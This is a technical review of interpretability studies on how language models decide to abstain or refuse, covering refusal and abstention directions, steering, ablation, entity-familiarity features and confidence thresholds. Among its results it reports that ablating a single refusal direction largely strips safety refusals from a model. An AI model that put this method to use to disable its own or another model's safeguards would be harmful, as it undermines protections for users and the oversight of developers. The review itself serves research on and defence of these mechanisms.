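A difference in means can also reflect differences that have nothing to do with abstention, such as topic or length. Itai and colleagues tried to remove such confounds by building pairs of questions that share a template and differ in one slot. One pair asks who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice and who wrote the invented Starlight Reverie. The shared words contribute about equally to both averages, so their effect largely cancels out in the subtraction. There were three sets of pairs:

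- Ambiguity. They deleted a detail such as a year from a clear question, or replaced its subject with a name that several things share.
- Missing knowledge. They replaced a real entity with an invented one of the same type.
- Harm. They replaced the harmful action and its object in a request with harmless ones.

The language model Kimi K3 generated the altered questions and then checked the pairs. Itai and colleagues calculated each direction from 64 pairs and tested it on 128 others.

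Matching does not remove every confound. Deleting a detail also shortens the question, and the invented names all came from one dataset, so they may have more in common than being invented. The test pairs came from the same process as the pairs used to find the directions, and nobody has tested these directions on questions collected in other ways.

Adding the directions increased declining, mostly when they were added in the middle layers. The change was clearly useful in one case. Asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance, Qwen3-4B had confidently named a bill from 1940. Adding the ambiguity direction changed both its written reasoning, which now included the possibility that more than one piece of legislation could fit, and its final reply, which became a request to clarify which one the user meant.

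The cosines between the three directions were low:

| Directions | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.16 |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |

Changing one direction nevertheless affected other kinds of declining. For example, Itai and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country. The model answered that Pineworth is not a real nation. After they subtracted the ambiguity direction, it named the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson.

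These cross-effects were asymmetric. Changing the ambiguity direction altered abstention on invented entities but not safety refusal, while changing either of the other two directions altered all three kinds of declining. Itai and colleagues note that this fits the cosine similarities, since the ambiguity and harm directions overlap least. But cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't explain why changing the harm direction affects ambiguous questions when changing the ambiguity direction doesn't affect harmful requests. The unsteered model declined every harmful request in the test, perhaps by a wide margin, so a weak indirect effect may have made no visible difference.

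### Why the two sets of cosines differ

The overlaps that Lim and colleagues found between kinds of unanswerable question (0.24 to 0.57) are larger than the 0.16 that Itai and colleagues found between ambiguity and missing knowledge. The two studies compared different kinds of question in different models, so their results do not contradict each other. An unsolvable problem and a false premise may have more in common than an ambiguous film title and an invented novel.

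The choice of layer also matters. Lim and colleagues compared all their directions at a single layer in each model. Itai and colleagues took each direction from the layer where it had the largest effect, so the three low cosines are between directions from different layers. Each layer changes the residual stream, so the direction for a concept can shift somewhat from one layer to the next, and comparing across layers may understate the overlap. Cosines measured within a single layer also vary with the layer chosen. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine between ambiguity and missing knowledge rises in deeper layers, while the one between ambiguity and harm falls.

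Finally, using matched pairs removes some differences that remain when whole datasets are compared. For example, if the unanswerable questions in several datasets tend to be oddly worded, the directions will share a component for odd wording, which will raise the cosines between them.

Small samples are probably not the explanation. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) repeatedly estimated the direction for one kind of declining from fresh sets of 32 prompts to decline and 32 to answer. Average cosines between the estimates were 0.96 to 0.99, so 64 pairs should be enough for a fairly stable direction.

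### Safety refusal and abstention

The search for abstention directions grew out of earlier work on harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that one difference-in-means direction in each model largely controlled safety refusal. Adding it made models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it greatly reduced their refusals of harmful ones. This raised the question of whether the same direction also controls abstention.

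The clearest evidence that safety refusal and abstention do not share one direction comes from Aaliyan's *Two Refusals or One?*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper. In Llama 3.1, the cosine between the two directions averaged 0.05 across layers and reached at most 0.18. Removing the safety direction cut the safety refusal rate from 98% to 16%, but abstention went from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be due to chance. If abstention depended on the safety direction, it should have fallen too.

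The low cosine is weaker evidence than the removal test. Aaliyan reports that a probe could separate the two kinds of question perfectly, but that removing the abstention direction had only a weak effect. The direction may therefore reflect the model's lack of knowledge without causing it to abstain. If so, its low cosine with the safety direction is only weak evidence about whether the two decisions to decline are related.

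Steering gives further evidence that the two kinds of declining differ. Lim and colleagues added either the abstention component or a safety direction to the same models, at the same layer and strength. With the abstention component, 87% to 96% of the valid replies that declined gave reasons such as missing information or a false premise. With the safety direction, 96% to 100% used the language of safety refusals. On the question about Caesar and Mark Antony, for example, the abstention component led Llama to reply that there was no record of such a person, while the safety direction led it to reply that it could not provide the information.

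### Evidence for a shared decision to decline

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, reach a different conclusion. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One set asks for the phone number of:

- a character in a novel, which the model should decline because the character is not real;
- a private individual who lives in the user's building, which it should decline for privacy reasons;
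- the Library of Congress, an answerable counterpart to the first request;
- the building's management office, an acceptable counterpart to the second.

Subtracting each control from its matching request gives one direction for declining for lack of knowledge and another for declining on safety grounds. The cosine between these directions peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in three ordinary models and a version of each with extra training in both kinds of declining, and it was 0.72 and 0.78 in two newer models.

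These figures are far higher than the others, even for the same model. For Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, Aaliyan reports a cosine of 0.12 between abstention and safety refusal, Lim and colleagues report 0.30, and Son and colleagues report 0.71. Since the model is the same, the differences must come from the prompts and the choice of layer. For Gemma 3, two of the estimates are close, at 0.68 and 0.72.

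Two choices by Son and colleagues make high overlap more likely in the matched sets. They report the layer with the greatest overlap, and they kept only the sets in which every model declined both problem requests and answered both controls. Each direction therefore captures the difference between prompts that the model will decline and prompts that it will answer, which includes the decision to decline. A direction from questions that a model *should* decline, but often answers, contains less of that decision.

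Part of the overlap may also come from the choice of prompts. In the phone-number example, both subtractions go from an institution to a particular person, so both directions would include that change. All the knowledge prompts also concern sensitive topics such as surveillance, fraud and personal data. A model might decline to look up a fictional character's phone number partly because the request resembles an invasion of privacy, and the "knowledge" direction would then include some safety refusal. The check on the models' behaviour confirmed that they declined but didn't establish why.

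Son and colleagues also report that each direction has 0.92 to 0.95 of its length along the line halfway between the two. These figures follow from the cosines, because two directions of length 1 with cosine c each have a projection of √((1 + c)/2) onto that line. Even perpendicular directions would have a projection of 0.71.

Their transfer test adds new evidence. A probe trained to tell safety refusals from their controls was 80% to 86% accurate on the knowledge prompts. A probe trained on the knowledge prompts was only 58% to 63% accurate on the safety prompts, where guessing would score 50%. Son and colleagues infer that safety refusal relies mostly on a shared component, while declining through lack of knowledge relies more on a component specific to it. A simpler explanation may be that the knowledge probe, which was about 95% accurate on its own kind of prompt, perhaps detected fictional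 names, which doesn't help with requests about real people. An unsuitable threshold could also account for some of the gap, as with the transfer of directions between datasets.

They propose that a model first commits to declining and then specifies the reason. The overlap between the two directions peaks between a quarter and halfway through the layers, while the part specific to each kind of declining emerges mainly in the final layers. In the final layer, the shared part makes "sorry" and "regret" more likely relative to "yes" and "sure", and the difference between the two directions separates words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy".

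This account is plausible for how a model words its reply. It is less convincing for how the model decides to decline, since it must already have detected that a character is fictional to decline for that reason. The late divergence probably reflects the model selecting an explanation to write rather than first detecting the problem.

### Eleven kinds of declining

Joad and colleagues compared a wider range of cases, computing directions for 11 kinds of declining from prompts in four existing datasets. Six kinds concern safety or content policy, including unqualified professional advice. The other five are requests that treat the model as a person, requests for things it can't do, incomplete requests, indeterminate requests, and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. None of the 11 isolates missing factual knowledge, so the comparison covers only some of the reasons for abstaining.

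In Gemma 2, the typical cosine similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. The safety and policy directions were more similar to each other than to the directions for incomplete or unsupported requests.

A cosine of 0.5 can arise here without any shared core, because ten of the 11 directions subtract the average activation for the same pool of benign prompts. The averages for any two of these kinds of declining form a triangle with the benign average, and the cosine between the two directions is the cosine of the angle at the benign corner. If all three averages are equally far apart, that angle is 60° and the cosine is exactly 0.5, even if the two kinds of declining have nothing in common. The typical values are therefore weak evidence of a shared core, but the nearly perpendicular pairs are good evidence of real differences.

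Adding any of the 11 directions led to much the same trade-off, in which models declined more harmful requests but also more benign ones. This similarity was almost inevitable at the strengths used in the main comparison, because most of the steered models declined nearly everything. Results at lower strengths are more informative. When steered enough to decline 66% of benign prompts, Gemma 2 declined 100% of harmful ones with the direction for humanizing requests and 98% with the direction for requests for help with crime. The humanizing direction had to be added at a higher strength to reach that point, but neither direction gave a much better trade-off than the other.

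The choice of direction does change the reason the model gives for declining. Joad and colleagues sorted 25 steered replies for each direction by the kind of explanation they contained. In Gemma 2, every reply along the humanizing direction cited the model's limitations, and 76% of those along the incomplete-request direction said that the request was unclear. The pattern was weaker in other models. In both Llama 3 and an older Qwen model, the humanizing direction most often produced safety explanations.

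Features found by sparse autoencoders may explain why the effects are similar. For each kind of declining, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on declined requests than on benign requests that the model answered. Of the top 1,000 features, 878 to 893 appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. A long tail of other features was specific to one or a few kinds. Steering with an average of the top ten features for each kind again made the model decline more harmful and benign requests.

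That overlap probably overstates how much is shared. A list of 1,000 features includes many with little connection to declining, and the shared benign prompts make the lists more similar. A shared feature also doesn't always have the same meaning. GPT-4 labelled one of them as requests to write harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as requests involving unsupported media when given only requests beyond the model's abilities.

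The removal experiments are harder to interpret. Joad and colleagues write that removing the safety direction eliminated most safety refusals, but 30% to 50% of other declining remained. In a separate test on prompts from all 11 kinds, however, removing this direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals into answers.

### Different directions with linked effects

These results fit together if a model represents different reasons for declining along different directions, and later layers use all of them to determine whether it declines. This would explain why removing the safety direction can leave abstention intact, and why adding any one direction is enough to make the model decline. It would also explain why the cosines vary so widely, because they would be low when the compared directions mainly capture the reasons and higher when they also capture the decision. Nobody has yet tested this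 account by comparing the different sets of prompts in the same model at the same layers.

Adding a direction also gives weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than removing one. A model can decline for many reasons, and adding a direction that represents any one of them may make it decline. Removing a direction shows whether declining depends on it.

Perpendicular directions can have linked effects, so a cosine of 0 between two directions doesn't show that their effects are independent. Suppose that a later layer adds up the projections onto two perpendicular directions, a and b, and the model declines when the total is above 1. If the projections are 0.7 and 0.5, the total is 1.2 and the model declines. Reducing the first projection by 0.4 leaves the second at 0.5, but the total falls to 0.8 and the model answers.

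Lim and colleagues found that weakening the abstention direction also weakened safety refusals in the models they tested, and that the cosine similarity between the abstention and safety-refusal directions poorly predicted the size of the effect. They recommend that developers who modify either behaviour also check the other.

The link need not cause harm when a developer trains a model to abstain better. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on a single example to change when it abstains. Afterwards, the model refused 98.4% of harmful requests, up from 93.8%, and none of the benign requests in the same test. The parameter change that this example called for had a cosine of −0.03 with the change that safety training called for. Unrelated changes to billions of parameters commonly have a cosine that close to zero, so the refusal rates are the stronger evidence that safety did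 not suffer.

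## What inside the model makes it abstain?

Adding an abstention direction to a model's activations can make the model decline almost any question, but this does not explain what moves the activations along that direction when nobody intervenes. Researchers have proposed three mechanisms: the model recognizes whether it knows the person or thing in the question, it declines unless something overrides that default, or it compares its confidence in an answer with a threshold. Each has experimental support, but the experiments used different models and kinds of question, and retests in 2026 cast doubt on some of the causal claims.

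### Recognizing a familiar name

The main evidence that models abstain when they don't recognize a name comes from Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They searched for sparse autoencoder features that separate known entities from unknown ones, mainly in Google's Gemma 2:

1. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata, with facts about each.
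2. They had the model complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest.
3. At the last token of each entity's name, they recorded which features were active in each layer.
4. They scored each feature by the share of known entities that activated it minus the share of unknown entities that did. A feature active on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones scores 0.7. To find features for unknown entities, they reversed the subtraction.
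5. They calculated the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked features by the lowest of the four.

Ranking features by their lowest score across entity types favours those that work for every type. A feature that scores 0.9 on players, films and cities but 0.1 on songs ranks below one that scores 0.5 on all four.

The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers. The top known-entity feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. The top unknown-entity feature was active on Wilson Brown, an invented player, and on *20 Angry Men*, an invented film. It was also active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", so it partly depends on whether the name looks familiar.

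### Steering with the two features

Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and researchers can steer the model with it. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, using 100 questions about unknown entities. They added a feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. The model declined almost every question with the unknown-entity direction added, and slightly fewer than usual with the known-entity direction. For example, it normally declined to answer about Wilson Brown, but made up an answer when the known-entity direction was added. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. By contrast, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering suppressed abstention as easily as it induced it.

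In another test, Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction. The model then declined to answer far less often. This is stronger evidence than steering provides that the model relies on the direction, but the change also removes, at every token, anything else the model writes along that direction.

The autoencoders were fitted to the base model, which Google had trained only to continue text. Their features nonetheless affect whether the chat model declines, which is surprising because models learn to decline mostly during later training. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The base model already represented whether a name was familiar, probably because this helps to predict what comes next. The chat model's training then included examples of declining, and the easiest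 way to learn from them may have been to link the existing signal to declining.

The features also affect the attention heads involved in recalling facts. In Gemma 2, early attention heads (the units that carry information between positions) gather an entity's name into its last token. Later heads read from that token and carry facts about the entity to the final position. Some of these later heads attended much more to known entities than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention even to a known entity, and adding the known-entity direction increased it.

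An unfamiliar name may keep facts from reaching the position where the model starts its reply. This would explain why the model fails to retrieve a fact, but not why it declines to answer, since a base model that lacks the fact guesses instead.

### A retest at natural strengths

Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as a typical activation. Adding a vector that long may affect abstention through parts of the model that the feature doesn't normally influence. Che and Li tested for this in the same small Gemma 2 model in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026).

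They first reproduced the steering result on 400 new questions about unknown entities, where adding the unknown-entity direction raised abstention from 33% to 79%. They then set the feature's value only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised abstention by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Setting it to the much higher value reached in the original steering raised abstention by 12 points. The rest of the 46-point effect presumably came from the later tokens that the original steering also changed.

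Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Across 148 pairs, the model abstained 27.7 percentage points more often on the unknown entity. Copying the unknown-entity feature's value from the unknown question into the known one reproduced 12% of that difference, or about 3 points. Copying the value from the known question into the unknown one removed 7% of the difference. For the known-entity feature, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%. None of these effects was clearly different from zero. The method can detect an effect, since setting a direction for refusing instructions to a natural value raised refusals by 29 points.

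This is strong evidence against a large role for either feature alone at that token, but not against entity recognition in general. When Che and Li replaced the single features with a difference-in-means direction between known and unknown entities, the effects were much larger:

| Model | Share of the difference reproduced in known-entity questions | Share removed from unknown-entity questions |
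|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, the direction's natural value is nearly enough to produce the extra abstention, but resetting that value barely reduces abstention. The model may carry the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate for the reset. In Gemma, abstention depends more on the direction, but the direction alone is not enough to produce it.

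Accurate detection also doesn't guarantee that a direction affects the model's behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated invented entities from real ones, but removing it left the model's next-word prediction for the invented country Norlandia essentially unchanged.

### Declining by default

A second explanation is that declining is the model's normal state, and something has to make it answer.

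The evidence comes from a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in 2025. They train a more readable component, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLPs, then replace the MLPs with it. This lets them graph which features strengthened or weakened which others as the model produced a particular output word. Anthropic researchers used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model.

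When the researchers asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, an unfamiliar name, it apologized and declined to answer. In the graph, this reply traces back to a group of features that the researchers labelled "can't answer". Features that are active in almost any conversation with a user feed into this group, so it appears to be on unless something turns it off. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened it further. Other features pushed towards naming a sport, but they were too weak to change the reply.

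Asked the same question about Michael Jordan, Haiku answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated features for known entities and known answers, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. To check this, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, and Haiku named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes expressed uncertainty.

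The same circuit can fail to stop a wrong answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is well known in AI, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. Some known-entity and known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku had apparently recognized Karpathy's name without being able to recall a paper he wrote.

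To illustrate how this can happen with invented numbers, suppose the default contributes 1.0 towards declining, a familiar name subtracts from that, and the model declines if the total is above 0.3.

| Name | Default | Subtracted for familiarity | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | Declines |
| Jordan | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | Answers correctly |
| Karpathy | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Answers wrongly |

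The model makes a mistake about Karpathy because familiarity with a name is an imperfect guide to whether it knows a particular fact. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured the gap between familiarity and knowledge in four Polish models. Even the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, had activations that separated famous athletes from invented ones almost perfectly, but it answered fully correctly about none of the 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion parameters, answered fully correctly about 19.

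The circuit in Haiku is less certain than its diagrams suggest. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question did not make Haiku decline, although they are supposed to help cause it to decline. Most interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural values, the same problem that Che and Li found in Gemma. The graphs describe a model with substitute parts that only approximate the original, and the researchers published cases where the method had worked well. Their experiments support the existence of such a circuit, but don't show how much of Haiku's abstention it accounts for.

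### Models that answer by default

Not every model declines by default. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) tested three small models on 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Some questions were about events after the models' training data ended, and others were about obscure earlier facts that the data probably included.

Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all of them about later events. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, although it got about two-thirds of those wrong. The model therefore seems to decline when a question shows signs of being too recent, such as a year in its wording, and not whenever it lacks knowledge. Kazei also searched a sparse autoencoder's features and found one that was active on every question the model declined, but none that specifically marked wrong answers. This would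 be expected if the model answers by default and gives a wrong answer when it lacks the fact. The evidence is not conclusive, because the autoencoder reconstructed the activations poorly and could have missed a feature.

Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, declined 475 (97.5%) of the 487 questions about later events that it failed to answer correctly, while Qwen declined only 37% of its own failures on these questions. Kazei places Llama with models that decline by default and attributes the difference to later training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions that they had confidently answered wrongly, but the published descriptions of Qwen3 and Gemma training include nothing similar.

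Training plausibly plays a role, but the rates can't establish whether Llama abstains or answers by default. A model that normally answers but is very sensitive to recent dates would also decline 97.5% of these questions. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to trace the connections inside Llama, as Anthropic did in Haiku.

### Confidence and a threshold

Familiarity and a default don't indicate whether a particular answer is likely to be right. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models use an internal estimate of this likelihood to decide when to abstain. Their four-phase experiment used 1,000 difficult factual questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?", each with four answer options.

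In phase 1, models had to choose one of the four options. Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the model gave its chosen option, after adjusting the probabilities to match actual accuracy on other questions. They also separately asked each model how confident it was.

Phase 2 added a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its confidence in phase 1 predicted whether it would abstain in phase 2 far better than the difficulty of the question or its wording did. The fitted relationship is roughly

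probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20))

where c is confidence in per cent. GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. At 97% it still abstains about 27% of the time, and at 57% about 73% of the time, so the threshold is gradual.

This is only a correlation, so in phase 3 Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions. To find a direction for confidence, they used other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each one, they subtracted the probability of abstaining from the probability of the best answer option. The direction was the average activation on 25 questions where this difference was large, minus the average on 25 where it was small.

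Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of questions. The table compares the strongest pushes in the two directions, with the shares of all questions calculated from the published rates:

| Steering | Questions answered | Accuracy on those answered | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 33.5% | 59.2% | about 20% | about 14% |
| Towards high confidence | 93.0% | 53.7% | about 50% | about 43% |

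So the questions that the model answered only under high-confidence steering produced almost as many wrong answers as right ones. The extra abstention under low-confidence steering was also not very selective, since it lost about 30 points of right answers to avoid 29 points of wrong ones. This is probably because Gemma's confidence is a poor predictor of whether its answer is right, with an AUROC of only 0.62, where 0.5 is guessing.

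The pushes were at most 6% of the typical length of an activation, compared with about 200% in the experiments with entity features. The smaller pushes make it much less likely that the effect comes from unnatural activations.

It is less clear that the direction represents confidence in an answer. It is defined partly by the probability of abstaining, so it would pick up any general tendency to abstain, whatever the cause. The same problem affects the analysis of why steering worked. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of probability between answering and abstaining, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. But Gemma always selected the most probable option, so a large enough shift towards abstaining makes it abstain by definition. A direction computed in phase 1, before abstaining was an option, would give a cleaner test.

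In phase 4, the instructions told models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but not at the point the instructions specified. When its confidence was c%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of roughly (1.8c − 97.6)%. At 80% confidence, that threshold is about 46%, so it abstained about half the time even though its confidence was 34 points above the threshold. Gemma rarely abstained with the same prompt, so Kumaran and colleagues had to choose a new wording from 20 paraphrases. Instructions can change when models abstain, but the effect is imprecise and depends on the prompt.

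The confidence that models reported in words also helped predict abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the probability of the chosen option. This was unexpected, because reported confidence was worse than that probability at predicting whether an answer was right. Activations just before the answer contained information about both measures. Models may therefore base abstention on a broader internal signal that each measure only partly captures.

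### Neurons that signal ambiguity

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* that one to three neurons can signal that a question is ambiguous. They use "neuron" to mean one of the thousands of numbers in an activation.

Researchers averaged the activations over all tokens of a question and trained a logistic regression probe to separate ambiguous questions from clarified versions. The probe was 91% to 97% accurate in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy fell sharply when they added random noise to the activation dimensions with the largest probe weights, which took one dimension each in Mistral and Gemma and three in Llama 3.1. Two datasets yielded the same dimensions, and a probe that used only these was nearly as accurate as the full one.

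To test the effect on behaviour, Zhang and colleagues steered the models on 500 ambiguous questions per dataset that they had originally answered. These are the resulting abstention rates:

| Model | AmbigQA, selected neurons | AmbigQA, whole activation | SituatedQA, selected neurons | SituatedQA, whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (1 neuron) | 18.0% | 68.8% | 23.8% | 73.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (3 neurons) | 52.0% | 62.8% | 50.4% | 93.2% |
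| Gemma 7B (1 neuron) | 13.2% | 53.6% | 11.6% | 56.8% |

In Llama, steering three neurons produced more than half the effect of steering the whole activation. In the other two models, steering one neuron produced about a fifth to a third of the effect. Steering the same neurons in the opposite direction turned between 17% and 56% of abstentions into answers.

These neurons may partly measure the length of a question, because the clarified versions add details such as a country or a year and are therefore longer. Brzezinka notes that a few neurons in language models have enormous values that depend little on the input. Suppose that one of them has a value of 1,000 at a single token and about 0 at the others. Its average is then 100 over a question of 10 tokens and about 71 over one of 14, so the average indicates length almost perfectly. This would explain why so few neurons are enough, why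 both datasets yield the same ones and why the probe already works in the earliest layers. It would not explain why changing these neurons makes the models abstain. It would help to know whether equally large changes to other neurons have the same effect.

*H-Neurons* (2025) found that amplifying a small set of neurons associated with wrong answers made models more compliant in general. They accepted more false premises and followed more harmful instructions. A retest, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirmed that the selected neurons predict wrong answers and affect accuracy, but did not confirm that they are special. The selection method picks a few representatives from groups of neurons with similar activity, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets tested. A small set of neurons can therefore be enough to read a signal that the model also stores elsewhere.

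### Stages of one process

The three main explanations are mostly compatible, because they concern different points in the computation. For a question about a named entity, they could fit together like this:

1. As the model processes the name, its middle layers register how familiar the name is.
2. If it is familiar, later attention heads carry facts about the entity to the final position.
3. At the final position, the model has more or less confidence in a possible answer.
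4. That confidence competes with a tendency to decline, whose strength depends on training and on the prompt.
5. The last layers select the opening words of the reply.

On this view, a default to decline and a confidence threshold are two descriptions of step 4. Claude 3.5 Haiku would have a high threshold, declining unless it has strong evidence for an answer, while Qwen3-1.7B would have a low one, answering unless something counts against the answer. The part that different abstention directions share may also belong to this step.

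Kazei offers evidence that the last step is distinct from the others. Steering Qwen3 near its final layer made 97% of previously wrong replies begin with words typical of declining, such as "As of", but only 30% of those replies actually declined. Most of the rest gave an answer. Forcing the same opening words without changing any activations had about the same result. Steering the opposite way made the model give wrong answers to most of the questions it had declined and right answers to very few. This late direction therefore affects how a reply starts but not the model's knowledge.

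Confidence must also form before the reply begins if it is to influence whether a model declines from the first word. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models form a representation of confidence while they write an answer and retrieve it later if asked for a rating. However, Kumaran and colleagues could predict both of their confidence measures fairly well from activations just before the answer, so an earlier version of the signal exists.

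The explanations make different predictions for some questions, such as those asking for an obscure fact about a famous person. Familiarity should lead the model to answer, while low confidence should lead it to abstain. Haiku's mistake about Karpathy suggests that familiarity can outweigh low confidence. The results for Gemma 3 suggest instead that familiarity with the names in a question is not a major source of confidence. If it were, the model's activations at the end of the question should have contained some information about how confident it would be, but they contained almost none before the model had processed the answer options. However, most of the questions were obscure, so familiarity may have varied too little to matter, and a model can judge multiple-choice options without recalling anything. Measuring familiarity and confidence in the same model on open-ended questions, and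 then changing each separately, would show which has more influence.

Entity recognition also can't explain abstention when a passage lacks the answer. Even if a model can answer many questions about Norman architecture, it has to compare the question with the passage to detect that the passage doesn't cover what came after Early Gothic. Confidence could still play a part, since it should be lower when the model finds no answer in the passage, but the experiments on confidence used questions without passages.

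## Why do models answer questions they register as unanswerable?

Models often fail to abstain even when their activations contain clear information that a question is unanswerable. The gap was especially wide in an experiment that tested Llama 3.1 8B on the 3,369 SelfAware questions, about a third of which are unanswerable. By layer 15 of 32, a logistic regression probe on the activations at the last prompt token distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind). The model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

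Wagner found that the words of the SelfAware questions are enough to separate the two sets fairly well, so the probe may partly detect topic and vocabulary. The low abstention rate depends on what counts as an answer. Many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, such as whether people invented or discovered mathematics. A reply that sets out both sides is reasonable, but a judge may not count it as an abstention. The judge here was a small language model, and people checked only 15 of its labels.

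Still, the model declined 27.4% of the answerable questions, a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Whether it declined was therefore almost unrelated to the distinction the probe detected, and may have depended mostly on whether the model had learned the fact in question.

### Reasoning models that notice the flaw

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because a missing condition makes a problem objectively unsolvable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* covers five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The problems came mostly from competitions, altered so that they had no answer, for instance by deleting a key quantity. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The researchers sorted the replies into three groups:

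- Correct abstention. The model replies "I don't know" or explains why the problem has no answer.
- Hallucinated answer. The model makes up what is missing. In one case it invented a $9.99 handling charge and used it to calculate a saving.
- Cognitive fixation. The model reasons until it reaches the limit of 10,000 tokens without giving an answer. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it. The model wrote that the problem might lack information, then went back to guessing what ⊗ meant.

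On 284 unanswerable test problems, the weakest model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, abstained on 17%, made up an answer to 28% and ran out of tokens on 55%. The strongest, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54%, made up an answer to 18% and ran out of tokens on 28%. Much of the failure to abstain therefore came from replies that hit the token limit, and some of those might have ended in abstention with a higher limit.

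To test whether the models had registered the flaw, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at each "wait" or paragraph break and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the fixation cases, the model could abstain correctly at one of these points. The researchers also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the explanations were often right. This test is weaker because the request reveals that the problem is flawed.

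Finally, they trained a probe on activations from the models' reasoning about 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and for most models it passed 80% by the end. This is consistent with the models gradually registering that something is missing. By that stage, however, the reasoning text often already expresses doubt, and the probe may be detecting those words. Its accuracy is therefore good evidence that the models register doubt, but not that they do so without expressing it in the text.

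### Interrupting the model when the probe detects a problem

The same researchers used the probe to trigger an intervention:

1. As the model reasons, divide the text into segments, for example at each "wait".
2. After each segment, average the probe's predictions over all the tokens so far.
3. If the average passes a threshold, insert an instruction. It warns that information may be missing, forbids unstated assumptions and tells the model to reply "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on a missing value.
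4. Have the model stop reasoning early and answer.

These are the results on the 284 unanswerable problems and 284 answerable ones:

| Model | Abstains, before | Abstains, after | Right on answerable, before | Right on answerable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
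| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The models also gave the right reason more often. The Llama model did so for 53% of the unanswerable problems, up from 14%. On a set of easier word problems, abstention rose by 7 to 30 points.

The inserted instruction matters more than stopping early. The Llama model abstained on 43% of the problems without the early stop, but on only 26% without the instruction. Stopping early without the instruction increased hallucinated answers in all five models, so a model that has to answer sooner may just invent the missing quantity.

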